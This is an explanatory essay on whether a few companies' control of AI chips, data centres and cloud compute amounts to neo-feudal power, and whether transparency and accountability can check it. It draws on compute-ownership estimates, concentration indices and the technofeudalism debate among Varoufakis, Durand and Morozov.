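# Does concentrated control of AI infrastructure lead to neo-feudal power, and can transparency check it?

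## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, electricity supply and cloud computing that developers need to train and run AI models. A few companies own most of the computing capacity, or compute, behind the most advanced models. Some writers expect this to produce neo-feudalism, a modern order in which private owners of an indispensable resource hold public authority over people who depend on them and cannot leave. Others expect AI to keep powerful institutions in check, including the companies that own the compute, by exposing what they hide.

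Testing either expectation requires knowing exactly what the owners control, because a chip designer and a chatbot company can withhold quite different things.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

Chip design comes first. Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and graphics processing units (GPUs) can do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI developers use. Its position depends partly on software, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Nvidia's CUDA programming environment has become the industry standard, so a customer who leaves may have to rework code as well as buy different hardware. Nvidia can also decide who receives a new chip first and on what terms, which matters a lot when demand exceeds supply.

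Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to other companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. It relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print circuits fine enough for the newest generations of chips. TSMC decides who gets a place in its production queue, and ASML can block a rival factory for those chips by refusing to sell it a machine. Governments can also limit access, as the United States does by restricting which Nvidia chips may go to China.

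Finished chips go into data centres, which are limited by power and cooling. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, reports that training clusters can require hundreds of megawatts, and that air cooling alone becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Beyond that point operators need liquid cooling, and a project may have to wait for a water permit. Substations also take longer to build than chips take to arrive. A utility, grid operator or planning authority can therefore hold up a data centre whose owner already has the money and the hardware. Some of these gatekeepers are public bodies, which is one reason not to treat the whole chain as the property of a few technology firms. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are seeking more control over it, and have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them.

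Many AI developers rent all of this from cloud services. The main providers are hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners. Of the five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out compute, while Meta keeps its own for internal use. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, tracks who owns what in H100-equivalents. This unit compares a chip's peak speed with that of one Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models, but both rent the vast majority of their compute. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which also train their own models.

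A cloud owner can refuse capacity, raise the price or serve its own laboratory first. It may also learn a lot about its tenants. According to the OECD, US Federal Trade Commission staff who studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers found in January 2025 that the deals gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. Tenants can switch providers, but *The AI Technology Stack* (2025), a guide from the American think tank Equitable Growth, describes switching as potentially difficult and costly.

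The next layer is the models. A frontier developer usually keeps its model on machines it owns or rents and sells access over the internet, so it can set rules of use, close an account, or reserve its best system for chosen customers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot withdraw. Control looks weaker at this layer than at the ones beneath it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers whose models offer the best performance for their price rose from two to eight in three years, and that most stayed in that group for only a few months.

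Applications are the part most people see, such as the assistant on a phone or the summary above the search results. Whoever controls the application picks the default model and can bundle it with products people already use. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for similar conduct with an earlier technology, tying its search engine and Chrome browser to the Android operating system.

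Companies could exercise most of the powers in this list, but there is much less evidence that they do so in AI. When the OECD surveyed the field in 2025, several authorities had opened investigations into chip designers, but none had completed an enforcement action directly about AI infrastructure.

How much people depend on an AI system also matters. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, takes three conditions from older studies of infrastructure: other people organise their work around the system, they need access to it in order to take part, and they cannot replace it without serious disruption. A model that a tax office has built its procedures around might meet these conditions, while a chatbot that suggests recipes meets none of them. Herrera also draws on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of "structural power", the ability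 to shape the conditions under which others act rather than to win a particular dispute with them. Owners of AI infrastructure plausibly have some structural power already, though this does not yet make them feudal lords.

### Four features of a feudal order

Lawyers and historians built the concept of "feudalism" after the Middle Ages, and many medievalists now doubt that a single feudal system ever existed. Still, four features recur in the societies that historians have called feudal, and they make a usable test even if few places had all of them in full.

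The most important condition is public authority in private hands. In parts of France around the year 1000, local lords took over rights that had belonged to the king and his counts. They held courts, collected tolls and market dues, and charged people for using the woods. They governed because they held land. To meet this condition, an AI company would have to make rules that bind outsiders, judge breaches and impose penalties, in matters where people would otherwise look to a legislature or a court. Being rich or lobbying well would not be enough.

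Another feature of feudal power is dependence without a practical exit. A vassal, a free man who had sworn service to a lord, could not freely leave. A Carolingian rule, reproduced in a class outline from Harvard's Ames Foundation, let him leave after any of five wrongs, including the lord attacking him with a drawn sword or sleeping with his wife. Under a companion text of 847, every free man in the kingdom was to choose a lord, so he had a choice of lords but could not go without one. A developer choosing among three large cloud providers may be in a similar position, so counting competitors is not enough to determine whether anyone can leave.

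Feudal lords lived on rent, which here means income from controlling access to something scarce rather than from producing and competing. Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand base their different versions of "technofeudalism" on such income. Rent is hard to identify from the outside. Nvidia's gross margin of over 70% could reflect rent, the reward for releasing better chips every year or two, or both.

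Finally, personal loyalty took the place of general law. A vassal swore an oath to one lord, and what he could expect depended largely on that bond, and few rules applied to everyone. The modern equivalent would be access by favour, where a company supplies its friends and cuts off its critics. A firm that serves anyone who pays the posted price does not require loyalty. Preferential deals come closer, but they still rest on general law if a court will enforce them.

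A company could have some of these four features without the others. If it had only trapped customers and high rents, the existing term "monopoly" would describe it. A feudal lord differs from a landlord in having public authority.

### Transparency and accountability

"Transparency" is ambiguous about who can see whom. Upward transparency is the public's ability to see what institutions and powerful people do, while downward surveillance is the ability of institutions to see what ordinary people do. Software that reads a million documents can serve either purpose, searching a ministry's contracts or citizens' private messages, depending on who has the software and who has the documents. The writer David Brin proposed reciprocal transparency, in which everyone, including the powerful, would be visible to everyone else.

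None of these is accountability. The standard definition of that term comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

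Bovens treats the last part, the possibility of consequences, as essential. The consequence can be a fine, a prison sentence or only a ruined reputation, and it doesn't have to be imposed by the body that asked the questions. For example, an auditor may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Nor does anyone have to be penalized, as long as they could be. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because it doesn't require anyone in particular to examine what is disclosed. A company can therefore be transparent without being held to account if it publishes a safety report of its own choosing and takes no questions on it.

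"Accountability" once meant that subjects answered to their ruler. Bovens traces the word to the reign of William I of England, who in 1085 required the realm's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. The word came to mean that rulers answer to the public only much later.

### The two arguments

Ordinary people have had some hold over the powerful because the powerful needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The case for expecting neo-feudal power is that AI could remove that need. The preprint *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation and AI-Driven Economic Concentration* (2026) predicts that AI will make most human labour economically unnecessary within about a decade. Production would then depend on compute, energy and models, and the income would go to whoever owns those. Everyone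 else might receive enough to live on, but they could not threaten the owners by striking, because nobody would need their work. Older elites also relied on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or change sides. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check as well, so the new order could be harder to overthrow than the old ones.

The opposing, optimistic case is that AI will make secrets harder to keep, and that owners who cannot hide what they do will have to answer for it. *Deception after the erosion of secrecy*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, makes the first half of this argument clearly, though the site's moderators rejected it under a rule against text that relies heavily on language models. Companies and states leave traces of their actions in many separate places, such as payments, shipments, satellite images and messages. The traces of a real event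 agree with one another, but a liar has to make every false trace agree with all the others and with any evidence that appears later. AI makes these traces easier to cross-check, so the effort needed to sustain a lie should grow faster than the effort needed to catch it.

Both arguments rely on forecasts. The preprint presents its steps as hypotheses, and some of its firmest evidence is Freedom House's finding that political freedom has declined worldwide for twenty straight years. That decline began long before the present AI boom, so it cannot show that owning AI gives anyone neo-feudal power. The essay acknowledges that it has no proof that lies become relatively harder to sustain as the volume of data grows.

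The second argument also requires two things, exposure and then restraint. If a cloud company quietly deprives a rival AI developer of compute to help its own laboratory, someone outside the company has to find out, and then someone has to be able to make the company stop.

Exposure could fail because the evidence sits on the company's own machines. The essay's author recognises this problem and lists, among three assumptions, that sensors, data and the AI to analyse them stay spread across many independent hands. But this assumption contradicts the first argument. If a few owners control the compute, they may also control the means of checking up on them. Whether AI can expose the owners therefore depends partly on how dominant they have already become.

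Even if every fact were public, the company might not be restrained. The rival may have no alternative, the regulator may lack the power to act, or the company may not care what people think. Jonathan Fox's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) makes this last point, that exposure works through shame and some people are shameless. The essay predicts that exposed institutions will stop hiding facts and start steering attention, choosing which truths people notice and when, but not that they will behave better.

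Authorities can also restrain a company when there is no secret to expose. In 2020 Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm, whose chip architecture many of Nvidia's competitors use, for $40 billion. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union feared that Nvidia would limit those competitors' access, and after long investigations Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned the deal in February 2022. The plan had been public from the start, and the authorities could challenge it because they had the legal power to investigate and block mergers.

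## How concentrated is control of AI infrastructure?

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

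Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. Epoch splits that half between the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the split for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It also adjusts for bulk discounts, because hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do and so get slightly more chips for the same money.

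The 71% could easily be off by several points. Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Its estimate of the share has since moved by about four points, though its estimate of the rise has barely changed. Google's lead also depends on counting in H100-equivalents, which ignore a chip's memory and software. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents come from its own TPU chips. China's share is even less certain. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the mainland in 2024 and 2025, and the top of that range would more than double the Chinese total.

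A bigger problem is that the figure is nearly a year old and the market is growing very fast. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were unfinished. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, judging by Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales kept growing at that rate, suppliers shipped roughly as much compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in all earlier years together. The five hyperscalers' share of the total would then have fallen to about 65% if they bought 60% of the new chips, or risen to about 76% if they bought 80%, a large majority in either case.

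Some claims put concentration higher than these estimates do. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute. By Epoch's estimates, no three companies could reach that share, because Meta alone has over a tenth and Oracle has a share as well. Wheeler may have meant the whole cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds.

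### Who uses it

Epoch AI counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's, so its ownership figures don't show who is training and running models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rougher estimate of that. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million.

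In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added figures for the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
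| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These add up to about 6.1 million, less than 40% of the compute in operation. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the systems that select which adverts and posts people see.

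Anthropic agreed this year to rent data centre capacity from another competitor, xAI. It will pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

Cloud providers can also depend on the AI developers who rent from them. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Epoch's figures imply that about half of the Nvidia compute Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to a single Texas campus that serves OpenAI. Oracle could hardly cut OpenAI off without badly hurting itself. The leading developers would gain more leverage if they kept expanding faster than the market. In a deliberately simple scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the world's compute.

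### A concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight.

Google's 25% contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers have 46 points of share between them, and if they had 11.5 each they would add 529, for a total of 1,154. This is the lowest total that fits Epoch's estimates, because any uneven split gives more. Suppose Microsoft had 17%, Meta 12%, Amazon 11% and Oracle 6%. The total would be

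25² + 17² + 12² + 11² + 6² = 625 + 289 + 144 + 121 + 36 = 1,215.

The five together contribute roughly 1,200 points. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, owned about 4% of the world's compute and adds fewer than 20 points. xAI adds about 8, and the dozens of smaller owners add little.

The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the American antitrust agencies call a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. World AI compute is in the moderate range. The agencies mostly use the index to judge mergers, which raise it by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. If Google bought Oracle, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 6 = 300, to about 1,500. That is below 1,800, but the guidelines also presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and creates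 a company with over 30% of the market, and Google and Oracle together would have 31%.

The index has critics even as an economic measure. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that counting companies gets causation backwards, because companies innovate to change the market they are in. This is a fair reason not to treat the figure of 1,200 as a forecast.

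The index is a much worse guide to political power, partly because it uses only relative shares. If all five companies grew tenfold together, the index would not change, but each company would have far more money for lobbying and far more of the economy running on its machines. The index also treats the owners as rivals. They compete for cloud customers, but they may well want the same things from a legislature. They also all answer to one government. If owners are grouped by country, at least 78% of the compute is American-owned, and that share alone adds over 6,000 (78²) to the index.

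Market share also doesn't show how much people depend on the owner. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that the danger to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they can't easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions reviewed. Meta owns over a tenth of the world's AI compute, but it has no cloud business and so no cloud customers to threaten. A small cloud company that ran a country's benefits system might meet all four conditions while adding only one point to the concentration index.

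### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip supply is far more concentrated than chip ownership. According to Voronoi, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The index for these five suppliers is about 4,800, four times the index for owners.

Even that understates Nvidia's position at the time. Google and Amazon made their chips mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei sold almost entirely within China. A company outside China that wanted to own its chips could realistically buy only from Nvidia or AMD, and Nvidia shipped about 93% of what those two sold.

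The index is even higher further up the supply chain. Even if TSMC made only 90% of AI chips, chip manufacturing would score above 8,100. The market for extreme-ultraviolet machines, where ASML has a monopoly, scores the maximum of 10,000.

These companies' limited capacity restricts who gets compute, even if they never refuse a sale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main constraints on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does most of that packaging, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the memory.

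### What pushes towards concentration

Cost is the most obvious pressure. Epoch estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Klein (2026) finds in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. This spending strains even the richest companies. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia* that Amazon's free cash flow has fallen to minus $42.4 billion, and the company has not cut its spending plans for the year.

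AI infrastructure is harder to pay for without a retail or advertising business to draw on. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute costs equaled 58% of that revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

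Outside investors can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips. Lenders agreed to most of this debt when Anthropic was much smaller. Under the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, promises to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last.

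A developer can get enormous amounts of compute without being a hyperscaler, but it gets much better terms if a large supplier vouches for it. Google would lose little influence through the deal, because it designed the chips and guarantees part of the rent on the data centres that will hold them. But someone tallying compute by owner might count the deal as a shift away from the hyperscalers, since an investment vehicle owns the racks.

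Scarcity favours companies that reserved capacity early. Marciniak points out that high fixed costs help those that can reserve it years in advance, and that their advantage compounds because more compute allows better models, which bring in the revenue to build more. Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much.

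Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals and tighten their hold unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1893 pushed about a quarter of American railway mileage into receivership, J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many of the failed lines into a few large systems.

The contracts behind Anthropic's expansion show how this could happen in AI. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease on the racks or arrange their sale. At Lake Mariner, one of the data-centre sites, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack, the intermediate tenant, stopped paying. Capacity would then pass from a struggling developer to its suppliers without anyone proposing a merger.

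Busts can also leave cheap infrastructure for newcomers, as the telecoms crash did around 2000. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is unlikely to happen again, because today's infrastructure owners are better placed to capture the gains, though it says open-weight models might survive a crash as a shared asset. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, while fibre and railway track last for decades, so a newcomer would have less time to profit from chips bought cheaply in a crash. Wheeler's argument is strongest for companies that depend on borrowed money and have no other business. The hyperscalers could suffer too, since capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits, but advertising, shopping and office software would probably keep them in business.

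### What pushes the other way

Owning the most compute has not guaranteed a lead in AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion by August 2026, while Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. Both companies relied on rented compute. Google owned more compute than anyone, but Epoch judged in May 2026 that its laboratory trailed both of them in coding agents, one of the most valuable uses of AI. This is the best evidence that companies that own compute do not automatically control what their customers build with it, at least while several owners compete for those customers.

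Nvidia also faces more competition. *AI: Google’s TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPUs, Oracle became the first other large cloud company to offer them, and a filing showed that Anthropic had tied roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments to them. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice what Google shipped at the end of 2025, but total chip sales probably doubled over the same nine months, so the TPU's share may have hardly changed.

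Even if the share does grow, Google, already the largest owner of compute, will benefit most. The rival chips also share suppliers. Broadcom and Marvell help produce over 80% of the custom chips that hyperscalers design, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by Hashrate Index, a trade site. TSMC manufactures both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

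Falling prices for a given capability spread control more widely. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and they are improving even faster at running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured by peak speed, grew 2.6-fold. Last year's best performance therefore gets cheaper to reproduce, even when the rent for a particular GPU rises. In hacking and other security tasks, the best open-weight model is only six or seven months behind the best closed ones.

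How much this helps depends on what someone wants to do. A hospital that needs a model to summarise its records can choose from more suppliers each year, and may be able to run the model on its own machines. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. A company that wants to compete with it has to keep up with that growth, and will probably have to rent computing power from one of the same few owners.

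## Is "feudal" the right description?

The economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand argue that large technology companies have changed the economic system itself. Other writers use "feudal" in a political sense, to mean that owners of property are taking over the work of governing. These claims need different evidence, and the political one could be true even if the economic one is false.

### Cloud capital and cloud rent

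In a WIRED interview, *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis summarised his thesis: "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism." He thinks rent is taking over again because of cloud capital, his term for networked machines that change people's behaviour. Ordinary capital, such as a loom or a factory robot, produces goods for sale.

Varoufakis's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (August 2026) restated the idea for Marxist readers. One of his examples is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. People teach Alexa about themselves by using it, and they come to trust it because its advice is good. Alexa then recommends a product and offers to order it. Amazon had no part in making the product but keeps up to 40% of the price. Varoufakis calls this cut "cloud rent" and compares it to what a landowner charges people to use land. He calls the users "cloud serfs"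 because every review, post and purchase improves the platform for its owner and makes it harder for the user to leave.

Varoufakis explains the timing in another interview, New Left Review's *Quantity to Quality*. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks created about $35 trillion, while austerity discouraged most businesses from investing. Only technology companies could turn that money into new machines on a large scale.

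In the 2026 restatement, Varoufakis also disavows several claims that critics had attributed to him. He denies that history is running backwards, grants that capitalism has always contained rents, and accepts that the technology companies invest enormous sums. He rejects the popular idea that personal data is the new land. In his view, the balance between rent and profit has changed, with rent becoming the main source of wealth and profit a minor one.

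He supports this with a small mathematical model. Let π be the rate of profit in ordinary production and ρ the rate at which platforms earn rent on what they spend. Each has a threshold, marked with a star:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

The positive constants α and β set the speed of adjustment. When the rent rate is above its threshold, owners move capital out of production and into platforms, and the profit rate on the remaining productive capital rises. Once the profit rate passes its own threshold, the platforms have expanded too far and the rent rate falls. By themselves, these equations make the economy repeat the same cycle forever. Varoufakis gets his long-run collapse of both profit and rent by arguing that the two thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates. The model makes the story consistent but can't show that it is true, and it would work just as well if cloud rent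 were called "monopoly profit".

The thesis also doesn't apply to most of what cloud companies and frontier developers currently sell. Varoufakis classes Amazon's rented server space and OpenAI's subscriptions as ordinary commodities, which earn ordinary profit. AI matters to him mainly because it will make cloud capital more persuasive. An assistant that remembers years of conversation could become so close to its user that leaving it would feel like a divorce.

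His one testable prediction is that companies selling AI as a commodity will have to switch to collecting cloud rent or go out of business, because a cheap rival such as the Chinese start-up DeepSeek can wipe out their profits overnight. So far customers have kept paying, and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has multiplied. But Anthropic is making operating losses again, so he could still be right.

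### Durand's walled gardens

*Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in New Left Review by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, summarises Durand's theory before attacking it. Durand starts from assets such as data, software and patents, and describes four sources of rent. Owners of patents and copyrights charge for their use. A company that runs infrastructure for a whole supply chain, as Walmart does, can charge everyone who needs it. Exclusive data sets are a third source. Finally, a company whose assets are mostly software can expand faster and more cheaply than suppliers with factories, so it ends up with a larger share of the chain's income.

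The feudal part of the theory concerns why people stay on platforms. In the history Durand relies on, capitalism became productive by separating land, labour and tools, so that owners could move each to wherever it earned most. Durand thinks platforms are reversing this kind of separation. Data is worth little apart from the users who generate it and the platform that collects it, so users can't take it with them and can't easily leave. A company in that position has less need to improve its product and can invest in "predation", Durand's word for capturing what others produce.

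Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, applies this to AI. He sees the building of data centres, satellite networks and cloud marketplaces as a race for the equipment that will coordinate much of economic and social life. A small business can't realistically opt out of the systems that its bank, its suppliers and the tax office all use, whereas a person can delete an app. For AI infrastructure, this version of the thesis is more useful than Varoufakis's because it doesn't depend on machines persuading people to buy things.

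### Do these companies behave like landlords?

Someone who lives off rent has little reason to spend money, and Morozov points out that technology companies spend heavily. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its research and development budget from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. In a second article, in August 2025, Morozov also cited the companies' spending on AI infrastructure and their price wars over AI services. He compared cloud computing to the industrial equipment that Siemens sells to factories. He also warns against mistaking a high cost of entry for rent. Google doesn't own the web pages it indexes, so a rival with enough money could index them too.

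Durand replied in December 2025 that feudal lords also spent heavily. They tried to outdo one another with fortifications, military campaigns and lavish parties, none of which made their lands more productive. He also pointed to the wider economy. In the United States, Britain and the euro area, net private investment collapsed after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024, and productivity growth has been falling since the mid-1990s. Durand argues that both would be stronger if technology companies were renewing the economy as capitalists are supposed to.

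The first half of this reply is sound, since total spending doesn't show whether a company is building something useful or restricting access to something. The second half is much weaker. Productivity growth began to slow before Google existed, and investment fell because of a banking crisis. Durand grants that inequality, finance and government policy play a part, yet he says the figures are enough to invalidate Morozov's thesis. The figures show stagnation, but not who caused it. They also stop just before the AI building boom, which has roughly doubled computing investment as a share of American output.

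Varoufakis answers the point about competition differently, by distinguishing market competition from rivalry. Medieval lords poached one another's peasants, and monasteries waged economic war on their neighbours, but neither was competing in a market. He argues that Toyota beat General Motors with lower prices and better cars, while TikTok gained on Instagram by attracting users and then keeping them on its platform. This distinction is plausible for social media, which is free to use, but hard to apply to AI models and computing power, whose buyers compare prices and performance and often use several suppliers.

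### Is it just capitalism?

Catalyst's *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism* rejects the new name. It says the word suggests lords who control serfs' labour through both direct coercion and ownership of something very scarce, while Durand and Varoufakis offer only tamer versions. The historian Andrea Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, thinks Varoufakis's diagnosis is strong but his term is wrong, because data centres and profits stand behind the cloud. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review in American Affairs, adds that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades. French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s.

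Morozov doesn't think that force, dispossession and government favours in Silicon Valley show that capitalism is ending, because capitalists have always relied on them alongside ordinary trade. New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was* objects that this erases the difference between capitalism and feudalism. The objection is fair, because if capitalism includes every way of taking wealth from people, no evidence could show that it had been replaced. But this problem with Morozov's definition doesn't show that Durand and Varoufakis are right.

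Both have partly retreated in response to this criticism. In his first reply to Morozov, a 2022 article in New Left Review, Durand called the likeness to medieval Europe and Japan "distant and incomplete". He defended the hypothesis as a kind of Pascal's wager, arguing that if it is wrong, the older criticisms of capitalism still stand, and if it is right, critics have gained a new tool. This understates the harm of being wrong, because a government that mistakes a monopoly for a new form of rule, or the reverse, may well choose the wrong remedy.

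In 2025 Durand took up the historian Guy Bois's definition of the feudal economy as small-scale individual production plus a levy that lords collected by political force. Durand accepts that today's economy is the opposite of the first part, because everyone's work depends on everyone else's. He keeps the second part, along with three resemblances to feudalism: dependence, a blurred line between economic and political power, and a drive to extend control. Varoufakis now says that whether the change goes beyond capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation". He also concedes that rent is very hard to measure, because company accounts lump it together with profit.

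So the economic dispute is now mostly about a name. Neither side has an observation that the other would accept as decisive.

### The historians' doubts

Many medievalists would object to the comparison because they doubt that "feudalism" accurately describes even the Middle Ages. In *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974), the American historian Elizabeth Brown argued that scholars had invented "feudalism" and then read the Middle Ages through it, passing over whatever did not fit. She wanted her colleagues to stop using the word. Twenty years later, the British historian Susan Reynolds reexamined the documents in *Fiefs and Vassals*. In the standard picture, nobles held their land from a lord in return for military service. Reynolds concluded that this picture owed a lot to lawyers of the twelfth century and later, and to the scholars who relied on them. Before the twelfth century, nobles mostly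 owned their land almost outright, and many owed service because they were a king's subjects rather than because they held a fief.

The historians David Addison and Merle Eisenberg argue in *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into "Neofeudalism"* (2025) that theorists of neofeudalism draw on "divergent medieval pasts" and create more confusion than clarity. If they are right, there is no single feudal system for the AI economy to resemble, and each writer has to choose which part of the Middle Ages to compare it to.

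One can still ask whether particular features of feudalism have returned. Morozov recommends this approach despite his hostility to the theory. Asking about a specific dynamic leads to a narrower and clearer claim than "neo-feudalism".

### Property-holders with public power

In *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, the American writer Brad Littlejohn defines feudalism as a political order in which large property-holders, rather than recognised representatives of the whole public, hold power over territories or sectors. This definition does not depend on rent. A company could invest heavily, face fierce competition and still hold feudal power in this sense if the government could not act in some field without the company's consent.

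Littlejohn's comparison is with fifteenth-century England. English kings had built one of Europe's first effective national states, but under Henry VI the Crown managed its money badly and could not reliably pay its soldiers and officials, so it handed much of the work of government to nobles. The Earl of Warwick acquired huge estates and command of Calais, which gave him control of England's largest standing army. He helped put Edward IV on the throne in 1461, then changed sides and briefly restored Henry. Nobles with their own incomes and followers could ignore the royal courts and dispense their own justice. Littlejohn sees the same thing beginning in the US government, which struggles to fund its agencies or match technology salaries and so contracts out more of its work. His main example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of its models.

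The comparison's weak point is that Warwick had an army. A contractor that employs the best engineers can bargain hard, but the government still has the courts, the police and the power to tax. Contracting out transfers authority only if the government can no longer take the work back or give it to someone else. One could check this agency by agency, which makes this definition more useful than the economic ones.

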